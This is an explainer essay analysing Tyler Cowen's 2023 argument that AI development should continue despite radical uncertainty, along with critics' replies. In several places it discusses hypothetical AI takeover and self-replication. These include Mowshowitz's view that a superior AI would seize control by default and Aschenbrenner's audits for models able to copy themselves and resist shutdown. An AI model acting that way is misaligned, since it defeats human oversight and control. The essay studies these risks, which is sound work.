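# Tyler Cowen's 2023 essay "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history"

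## What did Cowen argue in March 2023?

*Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* is a short essay that the American economist Tyler Cowen posted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, on 27 March 2023. Cowen argues that nobody can foresee where artificial intelligence will lead, that a long calm period in American life is ending regardless of what anyone does about AI, and that AI development should therefore continue. The essay drew long replies from writers who think AI might cause human extinction.

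Cowen is a professor of economics at George Mason University, where he also directs the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. He founded the blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok in 2003 and still writes on it daily. Since 2018 he has run Emergent Ventures, a grant programme for talented people whom other funders overlook. The Mercatus Center (2018) launched it with $1 million from the Thiel Foundation. According to George Mason University (2025), the programme had funded more than 1,000 people by June 2025, and Cowen had screened most of the applications himself.

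### Terms and setting

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its makers or users intend. Some people worry that humans might build an AI more capable than themselves and fail to align it, and that it would cause an existential catastrophe while pursuing some other goal. The best-known advocate of that view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist who founded the online forum LessWrong in 2009. Much of the argument about AI and extinction developed there, in a vocabulary that outsiders often find hard to follow. Cowen mentions LessWrong and Yudkowsky, whom he calls "Eliezer" and counts among the extreme pessimists.

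The essay came out two weeks after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March. Semafor's *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that 'surpasses ChatGPT'* placed the release in the middle of a race among technology companies. OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI had spent six months "aligning" the model, which here meant making it more factual, easier to steer and less likely to stray outside its guardrails. Yudkowsky was concerned with a much harder problem, how to control a system smarter than its makers.

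OpenAI's engineers had forecast GPT-4's final training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, quite well by extrapolating from models trained with 10,000 times less computing power. In the announcement, they added that some of the model's capabilities were still hard to predict. Its effects on society, which were Cowen's theme, were even harder to predict.

The essay was probably not a reply to the open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI development, though readers sometimes take it for one. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March on its own page, but Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted it to a forum only in the early hours of 29 March, and the press reported it that day. The link aggregator Upcarta (2023) lists Cowen's essay under 27 March, and Cowen does not mention the letter.

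The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. More than 1,100 people had signed by the time of Kahn's report, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023), including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Yudkowsky declined to sign, explaining in TIME that a pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. The signatories complained that nobody, including the builders, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the new systems. Two days earlier, Cowen had started from much the same ignorance and reached the opposite conclusion.

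### The argument, step by step

Cowen moves quickly between history, psychology and geopolitics, and he leaves some of the joins implicit. Put in order, the case runs like this.

1. Recent American life has had two unusual features: dominance over much of the world, with relative physical safety at home, and no truly radical technological change. Cowen, born in 1962, offers this as plain fact about his whole lifetime. He excepts only people old enough to remember the Second World War, or whom the government drafted for Korea or Vietnam. Everyone else has lived in a bubble "outside of history". He calls this condition stasis, and contrasts it with "moving" history, the periods of great upheaval for which he thinks almost nobody alive is prepared.

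2. AI ends the technological calm, and American dominance is under strain. These are forecasts, and Cowen holds them with different confidence. He is sure about AI. About American power he says that we don't know, and that much depends on Ukraine and Taiwan.

3. Nobody foresaw what the printing press, fossil fuels or fire would bring, so nobody can foresee what AI will bring. The first half is a claim about history and the second generalises from it. Cowen allows that people can predict the short term, if imperfectly; his target is the medium and long term. He also draws a judgement of value from the same cases. The press helped to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, and it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao and perhaps fed the Wars of Religion. Anyone replaying history would still choose to have it, he says.

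4. The right response is therefore radical agnosticism, "where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". This is an inference, and the essay leans heavily on it. Cowen does not go through the arguments for AI catastrophe and find a false premise. He thinks that debating the pessimists on their chosen terms is already a mistake, because the debate presupposes a foresight that neither side has.

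5. Long argument about doom breeds false confidence. Here Cowen makes a psychological claim. Destruction is easier than creation, and easier to describe: "boom!" is a complete story, while an account of how a society full of AI would hold together needs countless details that nobody has yet. Someone who reasons about the future from a blank slate will therefore grow gloomier the longer the reasoning goes on, whatever the truth is. Cowen's remedy is an "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)". The economist Friedrich Hayek held that no single mind can gather the knowledge on which a social order runs, and the philosopher Karl Popper that nobody can predict the course of history, since it depends on discoveries not yet made.

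6. Continued stasis is not on offer. Cowen imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing, radical uncertainty being a state in which nobody can list the outcomes or give them well-founded probabilities. He replies that we will face the uncertainty anyway, and probably soon. This is a forecast again, but he uses it to replace the question. Instead of asking whether to go ahead, he asks, "do we at least get something for our trouble?"

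7. With AI, we do. Cowen expects immense benefits from making intelligence more freely available, expects AI to help against other existential risks, and thinks it could prolong American leadership a little, since Americans were ahead in 2023. Waiting would mean facing "a 'more Chinese' version of the alignment problem". He rules out an international agreement on the ground that governments cannot revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. All of these are factual claims and predictions, apart from the preference for American leadership, which is a value.

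8. A civilisation that turned away from more intelligence would lack self-confidence, and such a society might perish with or without AI. Cowen puts this as a run of rhetorical questions. It is an appeal to character: he asks readers what kind of people they want to be, and offers no evidence that cautious societies fail.

9. So "we should take the plunge". Cowen adds at once that we already have taken it, and that Americans designed or tolerated a decentralised society so that they could. The recommendation and the description arrive together.

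Cowen's argument depends on two inferences, both of which critics attacked. The first is that because nobody can foresee the effects of AI, a catastrophe, like any other particular outcome, is unlikely. The second is that because stasis has ended, AI development should continue. A reader can accept either without the other. Someone might agree that stasis has ended and still think AI more likely than not to kill everyone, or might share Cowen's agnosticism about the distant future and still want a few more years to prepare for it.

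The end of stasis is also a weaker argument on its own than Cowen's phrasing suggests. If the world is about to become turbulent, that is no reason to add AI unless AI brings something good, so the answer to his reframed question depends on the benefits in step 7. The general benefits of intelligence would presumably still be available in ten years, but the rivalry with China gives a reason to go ahead now.

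### What Cowen did not claim

Cowen gives no probability for an AI catastrophe, but he doesn't call the risk zero. Existential risk from AI is "indeed a distant possibility", he writes, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". By "distant" he seems to mean improbable, not far off in time, because in the same essay he expects upheaval soon. His personal view is fairly clear elsewhere. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him from an interview in the magazine *The Point* as saying, "I've never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world".

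Cowen expects the good to considerably outweigh the bad, at least with the technology, but he also expects a lot of bad disruption in absolute terms and a good deal of panic.

Cowen supports "constructive work on the problem of alignment" as a way of improving AI, just as engineers improve other technologies, and mentions having paid for some of it through Emergent Ventures. He doesn't name any grants, but at least one on the public lists fits. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 19th cohort* (2022) includes Marius Hobbhahn, for "AI safety" and for writing on other topics. Hobbhahn later founded Apollo Research, which ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* describes as a safety nonprofit that works on evaluating AI models and on interpretability, the study of their inner workings. A month before Hobbhahn's award, Cowen announced one to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Emergent Ventures winners,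 eighteenth cohort* (2022), to help him develop a career as a public intellectual. Mowshowitz later became one of the essay's most persistent critics.

Cowen says little about policy. He argues against trying to "halt or slow down" AI, but he does not discuss testing requirements, liability or licensing, and readers can't infer his position on them from the nine steps.

### Where the picture of stasis came from

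Cowen opens by referring to "several of my books" without naming them. Three fit the description. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), he argued that American living standards had grown slowly since the early 1970s because the country had used up its easy gains from free land, the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and the schooling of bright children who would once have left early. He thought everyday material life, apart from the internet, had changed rather little since the 1950s. The book thus described what the essay calls the "absence of truly radical technological change" and gave an economic explanation for it.

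In *Average Is Over* (2013), Cowen pointed to intelligent machines as something that could end the slump. He predicted that they would reshape work, with high rewards for people who could work well alongside them and stagnant wages for many others. One of his models was freestyle chess, in which humans and computers play as teams. The book was about wages and talent, not extinction.

In *The Complacent Class* (2017), Cowen attributed the stasis to Americans' growing aversion to risk. He wrote that they moved between states less often, started fewer businesses and sorted themselves among people like themselves. He ended the book by predicting that this calm could not last, at home or abroad, and he took seriously the old idea that history moves in cycles. He was therefore already arguing that "there is no 'ongoing stasis' option" six years before GPT-4. The 2023 essay contains so little about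 how AI systems work because Cowen was fitting AI into an argument he had already made.

### The St Andrews talk

Cowen had put his views on AI risk specifically on record three months earlier, in *The Philosophy of Effective Altruism* (2022), an online talk hosted from the University of St Andrews in Scotland on 15 December 2022. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and part of the movement gives priority to existential risk. The abstract included the question of how that risk compares in importance with economic growth, the subject of Cowen's 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*.

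Cowen told the audience that he considered nuclear war, or major war generally, a larger risk than AGI. He thought such a war would probably not kill everyone, but could set civilisation back by millennia and leave the survivors exposed to other disasters, such as an asteroid they could no longer deflect. He thought the chance in any single year was quite small, but argued that small yearly chances add up. If the yearly chance is a constant p, the chance of at least one such war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Cowen gave no figure, but if p is one in a thousand, the chance over a thousand years is about 63%. He added that powerful weapons will probably get cheaper, so more people will be able to use them. This argument helps explain why, in the essay, he counts AI's possible help against other existential risks as a serious benefit. In making it, he also reasoned about war in the same probabilistic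 way that he rejected for AI three months later.

On AI itself, he was more accommodating in one respect than in the essay. He said that if someone could wave a magic wand and stop all progress in AI, he could "see the case for just stopping it". But he argued that nobody can do this globally, that the United Nations is powerless, and that the real choice is whether the United States or China comes first. He wanted the United States to win, so he favoured going "full steam ahead on AI".

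He was more pessimistic about alignment. He suspected that the people preoccupied with it had so far made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about the ways AI could do terrible things. He also doubted that the technical work could succeed, because even if 97% of systems were aligned, which he said would be a phenomenal result, the remaining 3% could still reproduce and take over. In the essay, he treats alignment research as worth doing and expresses none of this pessimism about the technical work.

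Cowen had already argued in December that nations would compete over AI and that global agreement was hopeless, but he had only begun to develop his radical agnosticism. He doubted that any utilitarian method could put a number on a future so unlike the present, though he was talking about utopias in which trillions of people or digital minds fill the galaxy. In March he applied the same doubt to catastrophe.

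### The Free Press version

In the first week of May 2023, The Free Press, an online outlet founded by the journalist Bari Weiss, republished the essay under a new title, "There Is No Turning Back on AI". Cowen's second version (2023) is nearly identical to the first. It adds a short explanation of AGI for general readers and, in the closing jab at old LessWrong arguments, a note that LessWrong is a blog. An introduction signed "BW" called it the best essay she had read on the subject and contrasted it with the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that week.

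The new title and the introduction both shift the emphasis. In Weiss's summary, the technology "cannot and will not be stopped". Cowen's own wording is less absolute. He warns of what will follow "if we do nothing", which implies that doing nothing is possible, though he denies that doing nothing would bring the calm back.

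## Does radical uncertainty make an AI catastrophe unlikely?

The first of Cowen's two inferences is that an AI catastrophe is unlikely because the consequences of AI are unforeseeable. He had been thinking about unforeseeable consequences for about two decades before he applied this inference to AI, mostly while drafting *Stubborn Attachments*. His case is stronger in that book than in the essay.

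### Why Cowen distrusts long-run forecasts

The book discusses an old problem for people who judge actions by their consequences. If trivial acts change history in ways nobody can trace, it is hard to see how anyone could choose an act for its results. For example, a driver who stops at a yellow light instead of speeding through it delays the cars behind. The delay shifts the timing of other people's days, which changes which children they conceive. A generation later, different people are alive, and one of them may be another Hitler.

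In his 2006 paper *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, Cowen answers that some goals are large enough to matter anyway. He borrows a case from the philosopher James Lenman. Allied commanders must choose between two landing beaches and have no military reason to prefer either, but they know that a dog will break its leg if they land on beach A. Lenman thinks the dog is too small a matter to settle a choice on which civilisation may depend. Cowen replaces the dog with a hundred civilians and argues that the commanders should then obviously pick beach B, however little they know about the other consequences. He concludes that deep uncertainty is a reason to discount small benefits and pursue big ones, which stand above the "ever-present froth".

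In *Stubborn Attachments* the big benefit is economic growth, because it compounds. An economy that grows at 3% a year instead of 2% is more than two and a half times as large after a century. Cowen wants societies to pursue growth as a firm rule, within limits set by human rights, rather than reconsider it case by case. He is much less sure about how to achieve growth. The 2006 paper gives the example of someone whose political view has a 2% chance of being right while each rival view has 1.5%. That person holds the best view available but is almost certainly wrong.

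Someone who thinks like this will be suspicious of an elaborate forecast of AI doom, and arithmetic supports the suspicion. If a forecast needs nine steps to hold, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the forecast has about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of being right. At 80% a step, the chance falls to 13%. People who find each step convincing tend to forget to multiply the probabilities. The calculation assumes, though, that catastrophe requires all nine steps.

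Cowen's other charge, that destruction is easier to imagine than success, is about how people form their beliefs. If he is right, we should trust the pessimists' estimates less, but we still wouldn't know that the risk is small.

The book also requires growth to be sustainable, a qualification that the essay leaves out. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), Wiblin, then research director of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, asked why Cowen wanted to raise the growth rate rather than make sure it never fell to zero. Cowen replied that his rule covers both. He said that earlier drafts had much more about existential risk, and that he cut this material because other authors were covering it but did not repudiate any of it. By his own standard, then, a technology with a serious chance of ending civilisation could be a bad bet however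 much growth it brought.

The 2006 paper is even less helpful to the essay, because in it Cowen treats uncertainty as a reason to take large, near disasters more seriously. He asks whether radical uncertainty about the far future should make us indifferent to a terrorist with a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, and says no. He argues that if the future really is incalculable, nobody can rule out that humanity has only a short time left, and if everything else is impossible to estimate, that possibility should get "decisive weight".

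### Cowen's own forecasts

Cowen gave Wiblin several estimates of how long civilisation will last. He called the chance that neither humans nor any successor species will exist in a hundred years "extremely small". He saw at least a 10% chance that civilisation would collapse over a thousand years to a much poorer and more violent stage, with some people surviving. He thought there was easily a 5% chance that two countries would exchange nuclear weapons within thirty years. He suggested that the most likely single scenario is that everything ends in about 10,000 years.

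These numbers are compatible with a modest agnosticism, since Cowen was extrapolating from the long record of war and didn't claim to know who would attack whom. But he reached them by letting small chances add up across a broad class of disasters, without specifying how a disaster would come about. Later, at St Andrews, he reached his view of war in the same way. People who worry about AI often reason like this too.

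Genetic engineering is the closest precedent in the interview. Cowen advised most people to be "deeply agnostic and also somewhat worried" about it. He said civilisation was on an acceptable path and genetic engineering was possibly a more important event than nuclear weapons, so people should probably be "more worried than cheering". Five years later he was just as agnostic about AI, but told his readers to take the plunge. Since he professed uncertainty both times, his different advice on AI must rest on his other reasons, the end of stasis and the rivalry with China.

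Wiblin also reminded Cowen of his old habit of keeping his confidence on controversial questions between 40% and 60%. Cowen said he now tried "all the more" to do so. Applied literally to whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, the habit implies a risk of at least 40%. Cowen presumably had more ordinary disputes in mind. Still, humility about a disputed claim is usually a reason to move an estimate towards the middle, and Cowen needs it to be a reason for an estimate near zero.

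### Scott Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave this inference its usual name, the safe uncertainty fallacy, in his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander thinks people had already made this mistake about timing. Before GPT-4 came out, they assumed powerful AI was decades off because they didn't know when it would arrive.

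Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he doesn't claim that doom is likely. He objects to Cowen's reasoning, and says he would do so even if AI turned out to be the best thing that ever happened. He tries three readings of the argument to find a stronger version.

On one reading, Cowen is appealing to a base rate, or how often something has happened in similar cases. Things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so under deep uncertainty we should assume that AI is very unlikely to do so. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that would not reassure anyone. No base rate exists for alien starships or for AI more capable than humans, and any substitute depends on which cases one compares them to. Humans have made perhaps a hundred major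 inventions since agriculture began, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. Alexander counters that a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one about a dozen times in human evolution and wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk of 100%.

Neither record is long enough to justify such extreme figures. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. It gives a risk of 1 in 102, about 1%, for the inventions and 13 in 14, about 93%, for the species. Both comparisons also have weaknesses. The inventions were tools, and people can only count them in a world that survived them. Some of the older human species lived alongside their successors for a long time, and a species that gradually evolves into another has not been killed by it.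 Alexander offers his comparison mainly to show that a base rate can't settle the question until someone has argued for using one set of cases over the other, which Cowen hasn't done.

On another reading, extinction is one possibility among many, so its probability must be small. This fits the essay best, and Alexander says it is roughly how he understands Cowen's remark that every future is a distant possibility. In his starship example, the aliens might be peaceful, long dead, or on their way to colonise Venus. If a hundred such stories get equal weight, "the aliens kill everyone" gets 1%, and thinking of a hundred more would halve that. The method fails because the stories are neither equally likely nor equally specific.

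The last reading is that a danger nobody has proved should be treated as having zero probability. Alexander compares this reasoning to doctors' statements in early 2020 that there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between humans. Nobody had done the study yet, and there was also no evidence that it couldn't spread. He says people have to make a best guess when proof is missing. He asks what Cowen's guess is, and whether "distant possibility" means 33%, 5–10%, or 1%.

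This is partly unfair to Cowen. He never wrote that things would be fine, and his case for going ahead with AI draws on much besides uncertainty. But I can't find a good answer in the essay to the objection that "unforeseeable" doesn't imply "unlikely".

### Adding up unlikely scenarios

Suppose AI will lead to exactly one of two hundred futures, each with a probability of 0.5%. Each is "pretty unlikely", as Cowen says. Now suppose forty of them end in extinction or permanent collapse. In one, a system seizes control of its own data centres; in another, a small group uses AI to build a pathogen; in a third, people hand over one institution after another to AI until they can no longer take any back. The chance of an existential catastrophe is 40 × 0.5%, or 20%. If the forty were independent dangers instead of mutually exclusive futures, the chance that at least one occurred would be 1 − 0.995⁴⁰,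 about 18%.

Cowen's premise is true in this example, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the total risk. If two of the futures were bad, the risk would be 1%, and if 180 were bad, it would be 90%. "Existential catastrophe" and "things go reasonably well" are both categories that contain a great many scenarios.

Cowen's agnosticism is a reasonable objection to people who are nearly certain of doom. Anyone who puts the risk at 99% is claiming to know that almost every one of the two hundred futures ends badly, and Cowen can reasonably ask how they know. But the same agnosticism means he can't claim to know that almost none of them end badly.

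### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

Alexander proposes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives another figure should justify it. By this rule, total uncertainty about whether AI will cause a catastrophe would mean assigning it a 50% chance, which is far more alarming than Cowen allows.

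Treating the possibilities as equally likely doesn't settle the probability of catastrophe, because the answer depends on how one divides them up. If the possibilities are catastrophe and no catastrophe, catastrophe gets 50%. If they are catastrophe, stagnation and flourishing, it gets 33%, and if flourishing is split into two kinds, it gets 25%. The economist John Maynard Keynes made the same point a century ago about a book of unknown colour. If "the book is red" has a probability of one half, so do "the book is black" and "the book is blue", and the three add up to 150%.

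Alexander had made much the same objection to the list of alien scenarios, complaining that its items weren't equally specific. The objection also applies to his own rule. Ignorance alone supports neither a low probability nor 50%. His 33% doesn't depend on the rule, since he says he reached it by thinking about the question for a long time.

### Is catastrophe a narrow scenario?

Mowshowitz, who answered the essay almost line by line, objects to Cowen's assumption that things go normally in most futures and that doom requires a particular and rather unlikely story. If people build something that is more intelligent than they are, works faster, can copy itself and pursues goals that someone has given it, he expects it to take control of the future by default. He thinks this could happen in many ways, so refuting one of them changes little. Multiplying the probabilities of nine steps doesn't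 apply to his argument, because he denies that the nine steps are needed.

A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict who will win without being able to predict the moves. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about fire, one of Cowen's own examples. An observer might well have guessed that humans would use fire to dominate the Earth, at the expense of much that other animals value, even though nobody could have foreseen the details. He adds that true agnosticism would be grim, because most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing humans care about. The world suits us because human intelligence has been shaping it.

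That last argument has the same weakness as the 50% rule, since it treats all possible arrangements as equally likely. Developers train AI systems on human writing and select them for usefulness to humans, so these systems are not a random sample of possible minds. The main dispute is whether that selection would still shape the behavior of a system much more capable than its makers, and nobody can settle it by counting possibilities. Mowshowitz is not certain of the outcome, and he shares Cowen's enthusiasm for almost every other technology and for systems at the level of GPT-4.

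### The empiricist defence and the forecasting record

Cowen's defenders can appeal to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that people learn what causes what only from experience. Nobody has experience of a superintelligent machine, so nobody can work out by reasoning alone what one would do. Hume also warned in "Of Commerce" against anyone who would "connect too long a chain of consequences together", since something is sure to upset the reasoning. His history of England is full of events that depended on circumstances no contemporary could have grasped. On this view, people should learn about AI risk by studying real systems and revising their opinions as results come in.

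This argument supports agnosticism well, but it gives little reason to think a catastrophe is unlikely. A Humean should have wide error bars in both directions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that future evidence will justify putting the risk at 5% or more. Their estimate today must be at least 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. Anyone who expects to learn a lot from experience therefore can't consistently start with an estimate near zero.

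Some forecasts about AI can now be checked. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people, some experts on particular threats and others "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers had become known. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

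| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This gives Cowen's argument some support. People chosen for their skill or knowledge misjudged AI over only three years, so there is little reason to trust their forecasts over eighty. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so we can't yet use track records to decide whom to believe about extinction. A simple rule that nothing would change did at least as well as the individual forecasters, partly because many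 questions concerned dramatic events that didn't happen.

Other results count against Cowen's view. Forecasters' errors on AI ran in one direction, and people who felt sure a capability was distant were the most surprised. Extrapolating the current trend, a very crude method, also beat the individual forecasters, so some of the future was predictable. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasts carry no information.

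None of this measures the danger itself. The four questions about AI all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than four, and a model that wins a gold medal in mathematics may be safe. Forecasters also sometimes overestimate progress. The same people expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

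### Choosing without probabilities

Even if people know too little to assign a probability to catastrophe, they still have to decide what to do. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and most favour caution when one option could end in disaster. Suppose AI will be either easy or hard to control, developers can move quickly or slowly, and the outcomes have the following values on a common scale.

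| | Easy to control | Hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Go fast | 100 | −1,000 |
| Go slowly | 80 | −200 |

The maximin rule picks the choice with the least bad worst result, which here is going slowly. The minimax regret rule picks the choice with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one in the same circumstances. The maximum regret is 800 for going fast and 20 for going slowly, so this rule also favours going slowly. If the two columns are equally probable, the average result is −450 for going fast and −60 for going slowly. Another rule weighs the best result against the worst according to a person's optimism, and it favours going fast only if the best result gets at least about 98% of the weight.

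Cowen could object that such rules would block any project that someone can imagine ending in disaster. Maximin is especially vulnerable to this objection because it ignores how likely the worst case is. Cowen is aware of the problem, and told Wiblin that his own argument for growth might be a version of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff overrides everything else.

Cowen has a better answer, which is to dispute the −200 in the bottom right-hand box. That figure assumes that going slowly makes a bad outcome much less bad. If a rival would build the same system anyway, or if the world would become just as dangerous without it, the figure might also be −1,000. The two choices would then tie under maximin, and going fast would be the better choice under the other rules.

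## If stability is ending anyway, should AI development go ahead?

Cowen asks readers to compare two kinds of upheaval, one with AI's benefits and one without them, and he thinks the choice between them is easy. Even someone who thinks AI could well cause a catastrophe might accept Cowen's second inference and favour going ahead, provided the alternative is nearly as dangerous and offers less.

### The plane that may not land

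Cowen argues that the relative safety of the recent past is ending anyway, so forgoing AI would be dangerous too. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks people can keep that safety simply by declining AI. But people deciding whether to go ahead would still want to know how dangerous AI is, and Cowen says nobody can know.

Comparing a future with AI to one without it requires at least rough probabilities. Suppose that upheaval without AI carries a 1% chance of existential catastrophe and otherwise leads to a future worth 100, for an expected value of 99. If AI raises the value of a good future to 150, going ahead is better as long as the risk with AI stays below 34%, because 150 × 0.66 is 99. If AI raises the value only to 105, the risk has to stay below about 6%. Large benefits can therefore justify a large risk, which supports Cowen's argument. But he can't say whether the risk is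 below the threshold if he declines to estimate it.

Cowen would not need the estimate if AI lowered the total risk, since going ahead would then be better on every count. He says that AI can help with other existential risks. But judging whether that help outweighs the danger AI adds also requires estimating probabilities, and it depends on long-run effects that he thinks nobody can foresee.

Cowen's claim that the stasis will end "anyway" also has a problem. The stasis has two features, American dominance and the absence of radical technological change, and the second is ending because of AI. (In the Marginal Revolution post, Cowen mentions biomedicine as another possible cause and sets it aside.) If people could stop AI, that half of the stasis might well continue, so its end is no argument against stopping. Only American dominance might end whatever happens to AI, and Cowen says we don't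 know whether it will. The reframing therefore depends on his other claim, that nobody can hold AI back.

Mowshowitz answered that he would refuse to board even with 90% confidence in a safe landing. If someone told him that everybody would have to fly eventually, he would work on airplane safety. This turns the choice between AI and no AI into a choice between AI now and AI later. In the example with a good future worth 150, say the risk is 10% now and would be 5% after some years of safety work. Waiting raises the expected value from 135 to 142.5, so it is worthwhile unless the delay reduces that value by more than 7.5. It might, if people die of diseases that AI would have cured or a hostile state develops AI first.

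### Was there a stasis to end?

The claim of stasis puzzled Mowshowitz. In his own lifetime Americans had gone from using rotary telephones and almost no computers to spending most of the day on networked devices, and he asked how much of human history had seen faster technological change. The economics writer Noah Smith (2023) objected similarly the day after the essay appeared. He called the essay very good but strongly disagreed with one of its basic premises, arguing that truly radical technological change had been under way for over a decade.

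Cowen could reply, in line with *The Great Stagnation*, that a technology can take up much of people's time without making them much richer. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge change by how people spend their time or by how much richer they become.

Mowshowitz also thought he had lived through moving history in March 2020. He granted that the Black Death, the Industrial Revolution and the Second World War had larger long-run effects, but he thought Covid changed daily life faster than any of them, and almost entirely for the worse. The printing press, by contrast, changed life so slowly that most Europeans could live between 1440 and the Reformation without noticing it. If he is right, the printing press, Cowen's favourite precedent, is a poor guide to a change Cowen expects to be abrupt.

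These objections weaken Cowen's argument only to a limited extent. Americans may be better prepared for the next technological revolution than he fears if they have already absorbed one. If Covid is typical of moving history, the arrival of such history is hardly a reason to hurry. The rivalry with China gives Cowen a better reason for haste.

### China and the missing third option

Mowshowitz illustrated the China argument with figures that he did not endorse. In his example, building AGI quickly in America brings a 50% chance that everyone dies, while leaving it to China brings a 75% chance. If those are the only options, an American who wants people to survive should build quickly. Mowshowitz accepted that there might be no way out of this dilemma, but he objected to treating the 50% as undefined and therefore close to zero, which is the safe uncertainty fallacy.

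America could also keep building but spend an extra year on safety. Suppose this cuts the risk to 30% if America still gets there first, and let q be the chance that China overtakes it during that year. The total risk is 30% × (1 − q) + 75% × q.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| America builds quickly | 50% |
| China builds first | 75% |
| America takes an extra year, with a 20% chance that China overtakes it | 39% |
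| America takes an extra year, with a 60% chance that China overtakes it | 57% |

Taking the extra year is better if q is below 44%. If the year cuts the risk only to 49%, q has to be below 4%. So the China argument depends on how much a delay reduces the risk and how likely it is to lose the lead, and Cowen doesn't estimate either.

The argument also depends on alignment being at least partly achievable. Whether American or Chinese developers build AGI matters mainly if they can control it, or if one country's developers would be more careful. In another version of Mowshowitz's example, the risk of extinction is 50% whoever builds AGI, but the survivors of a Chinese victory live under totalitarian rule. People can reasonably care a great deal about which of these futures the survivors get, but an American victory would not reduce the risk of extinction.

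Mowshowitz conceded that advances would continue and that he had no hope of preventing GPT-5. But he doubted that China could make real progress on its own rather than by imitating American work, and he noted that other safety concerns were already slowing AI down. He also thought that Americans who assumed a deal was impossible would make the race faster and less safe.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's reply

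In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, published on 6 April 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner accepted the China argument but still disagreed with Cowen. Aschenbrenner, a young researcher who later joined OpenAI's alignment team, had debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference. In a footnote, he reports Cowen's complaint that Alexander and Mowshowitz had neither applied historical analysis nor addressed China. The complaint applies more to Alexander, who mainly discussed whether uncertainty implies safety. Mowshowitz had discussed fire, printing and China, though he answered the China argument with a hypothetical example instead of history.

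Aschenbrenner agrees with Cowen that AI will be transformative, that the bubble "outside of history" may be ending, and that the good will probably outweigh the bad. But he expects AGI to be the most powerful weapon ever made, because its owner would have the equivalent of 100 million of the world's smartest researchers, who could work on a bioweapon as easily as on a cure. Since the free world only barely beat back totalitarian powers twice in the last century, he concludes that the United States must beat China. He also recalls Cold War accidents, such as when stray geese nearly triggered a nuclear warning system. A country that builds such a weapon has to be sure it can control it, and nobody had a convincing plan for controlling AI systems smarter than people. He thinks this worry doesn't require a nine-part argument or faith in any specific scenario.

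He rejects the choice between stasis and plunging ahead with AI by comparing it to the early debate about Covid, in which one camp wanted endless lockdowns and another wanted to let the virus spread. The better course was to develop vaccines as fast as possible and rely on masks and voluntary distancing in the meantime. Cowen himself had supported such policies and helped fund research through the Fast Grants programme.

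For AI, Aschenbrenner's equivalent of the vaccine was a crash programme on alignment, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine effort. He wanted billion-dollar projects that employed the world's best machine learning researchers, and he thought private money could pay for them. His equivalent of masks was independent audits. Before a laboratory released a powerful model, outside testers would check whether it could help someone build a bioweapon, or could copy itself across the internet and resist shutdown. If the model had such abilities and failed the safety checks, the laboratory would hold it back until the technical problems were solved. Otherwise the laboratory could go ahead. He preferred voluntary commitments because he distrusted the regulators of the day.

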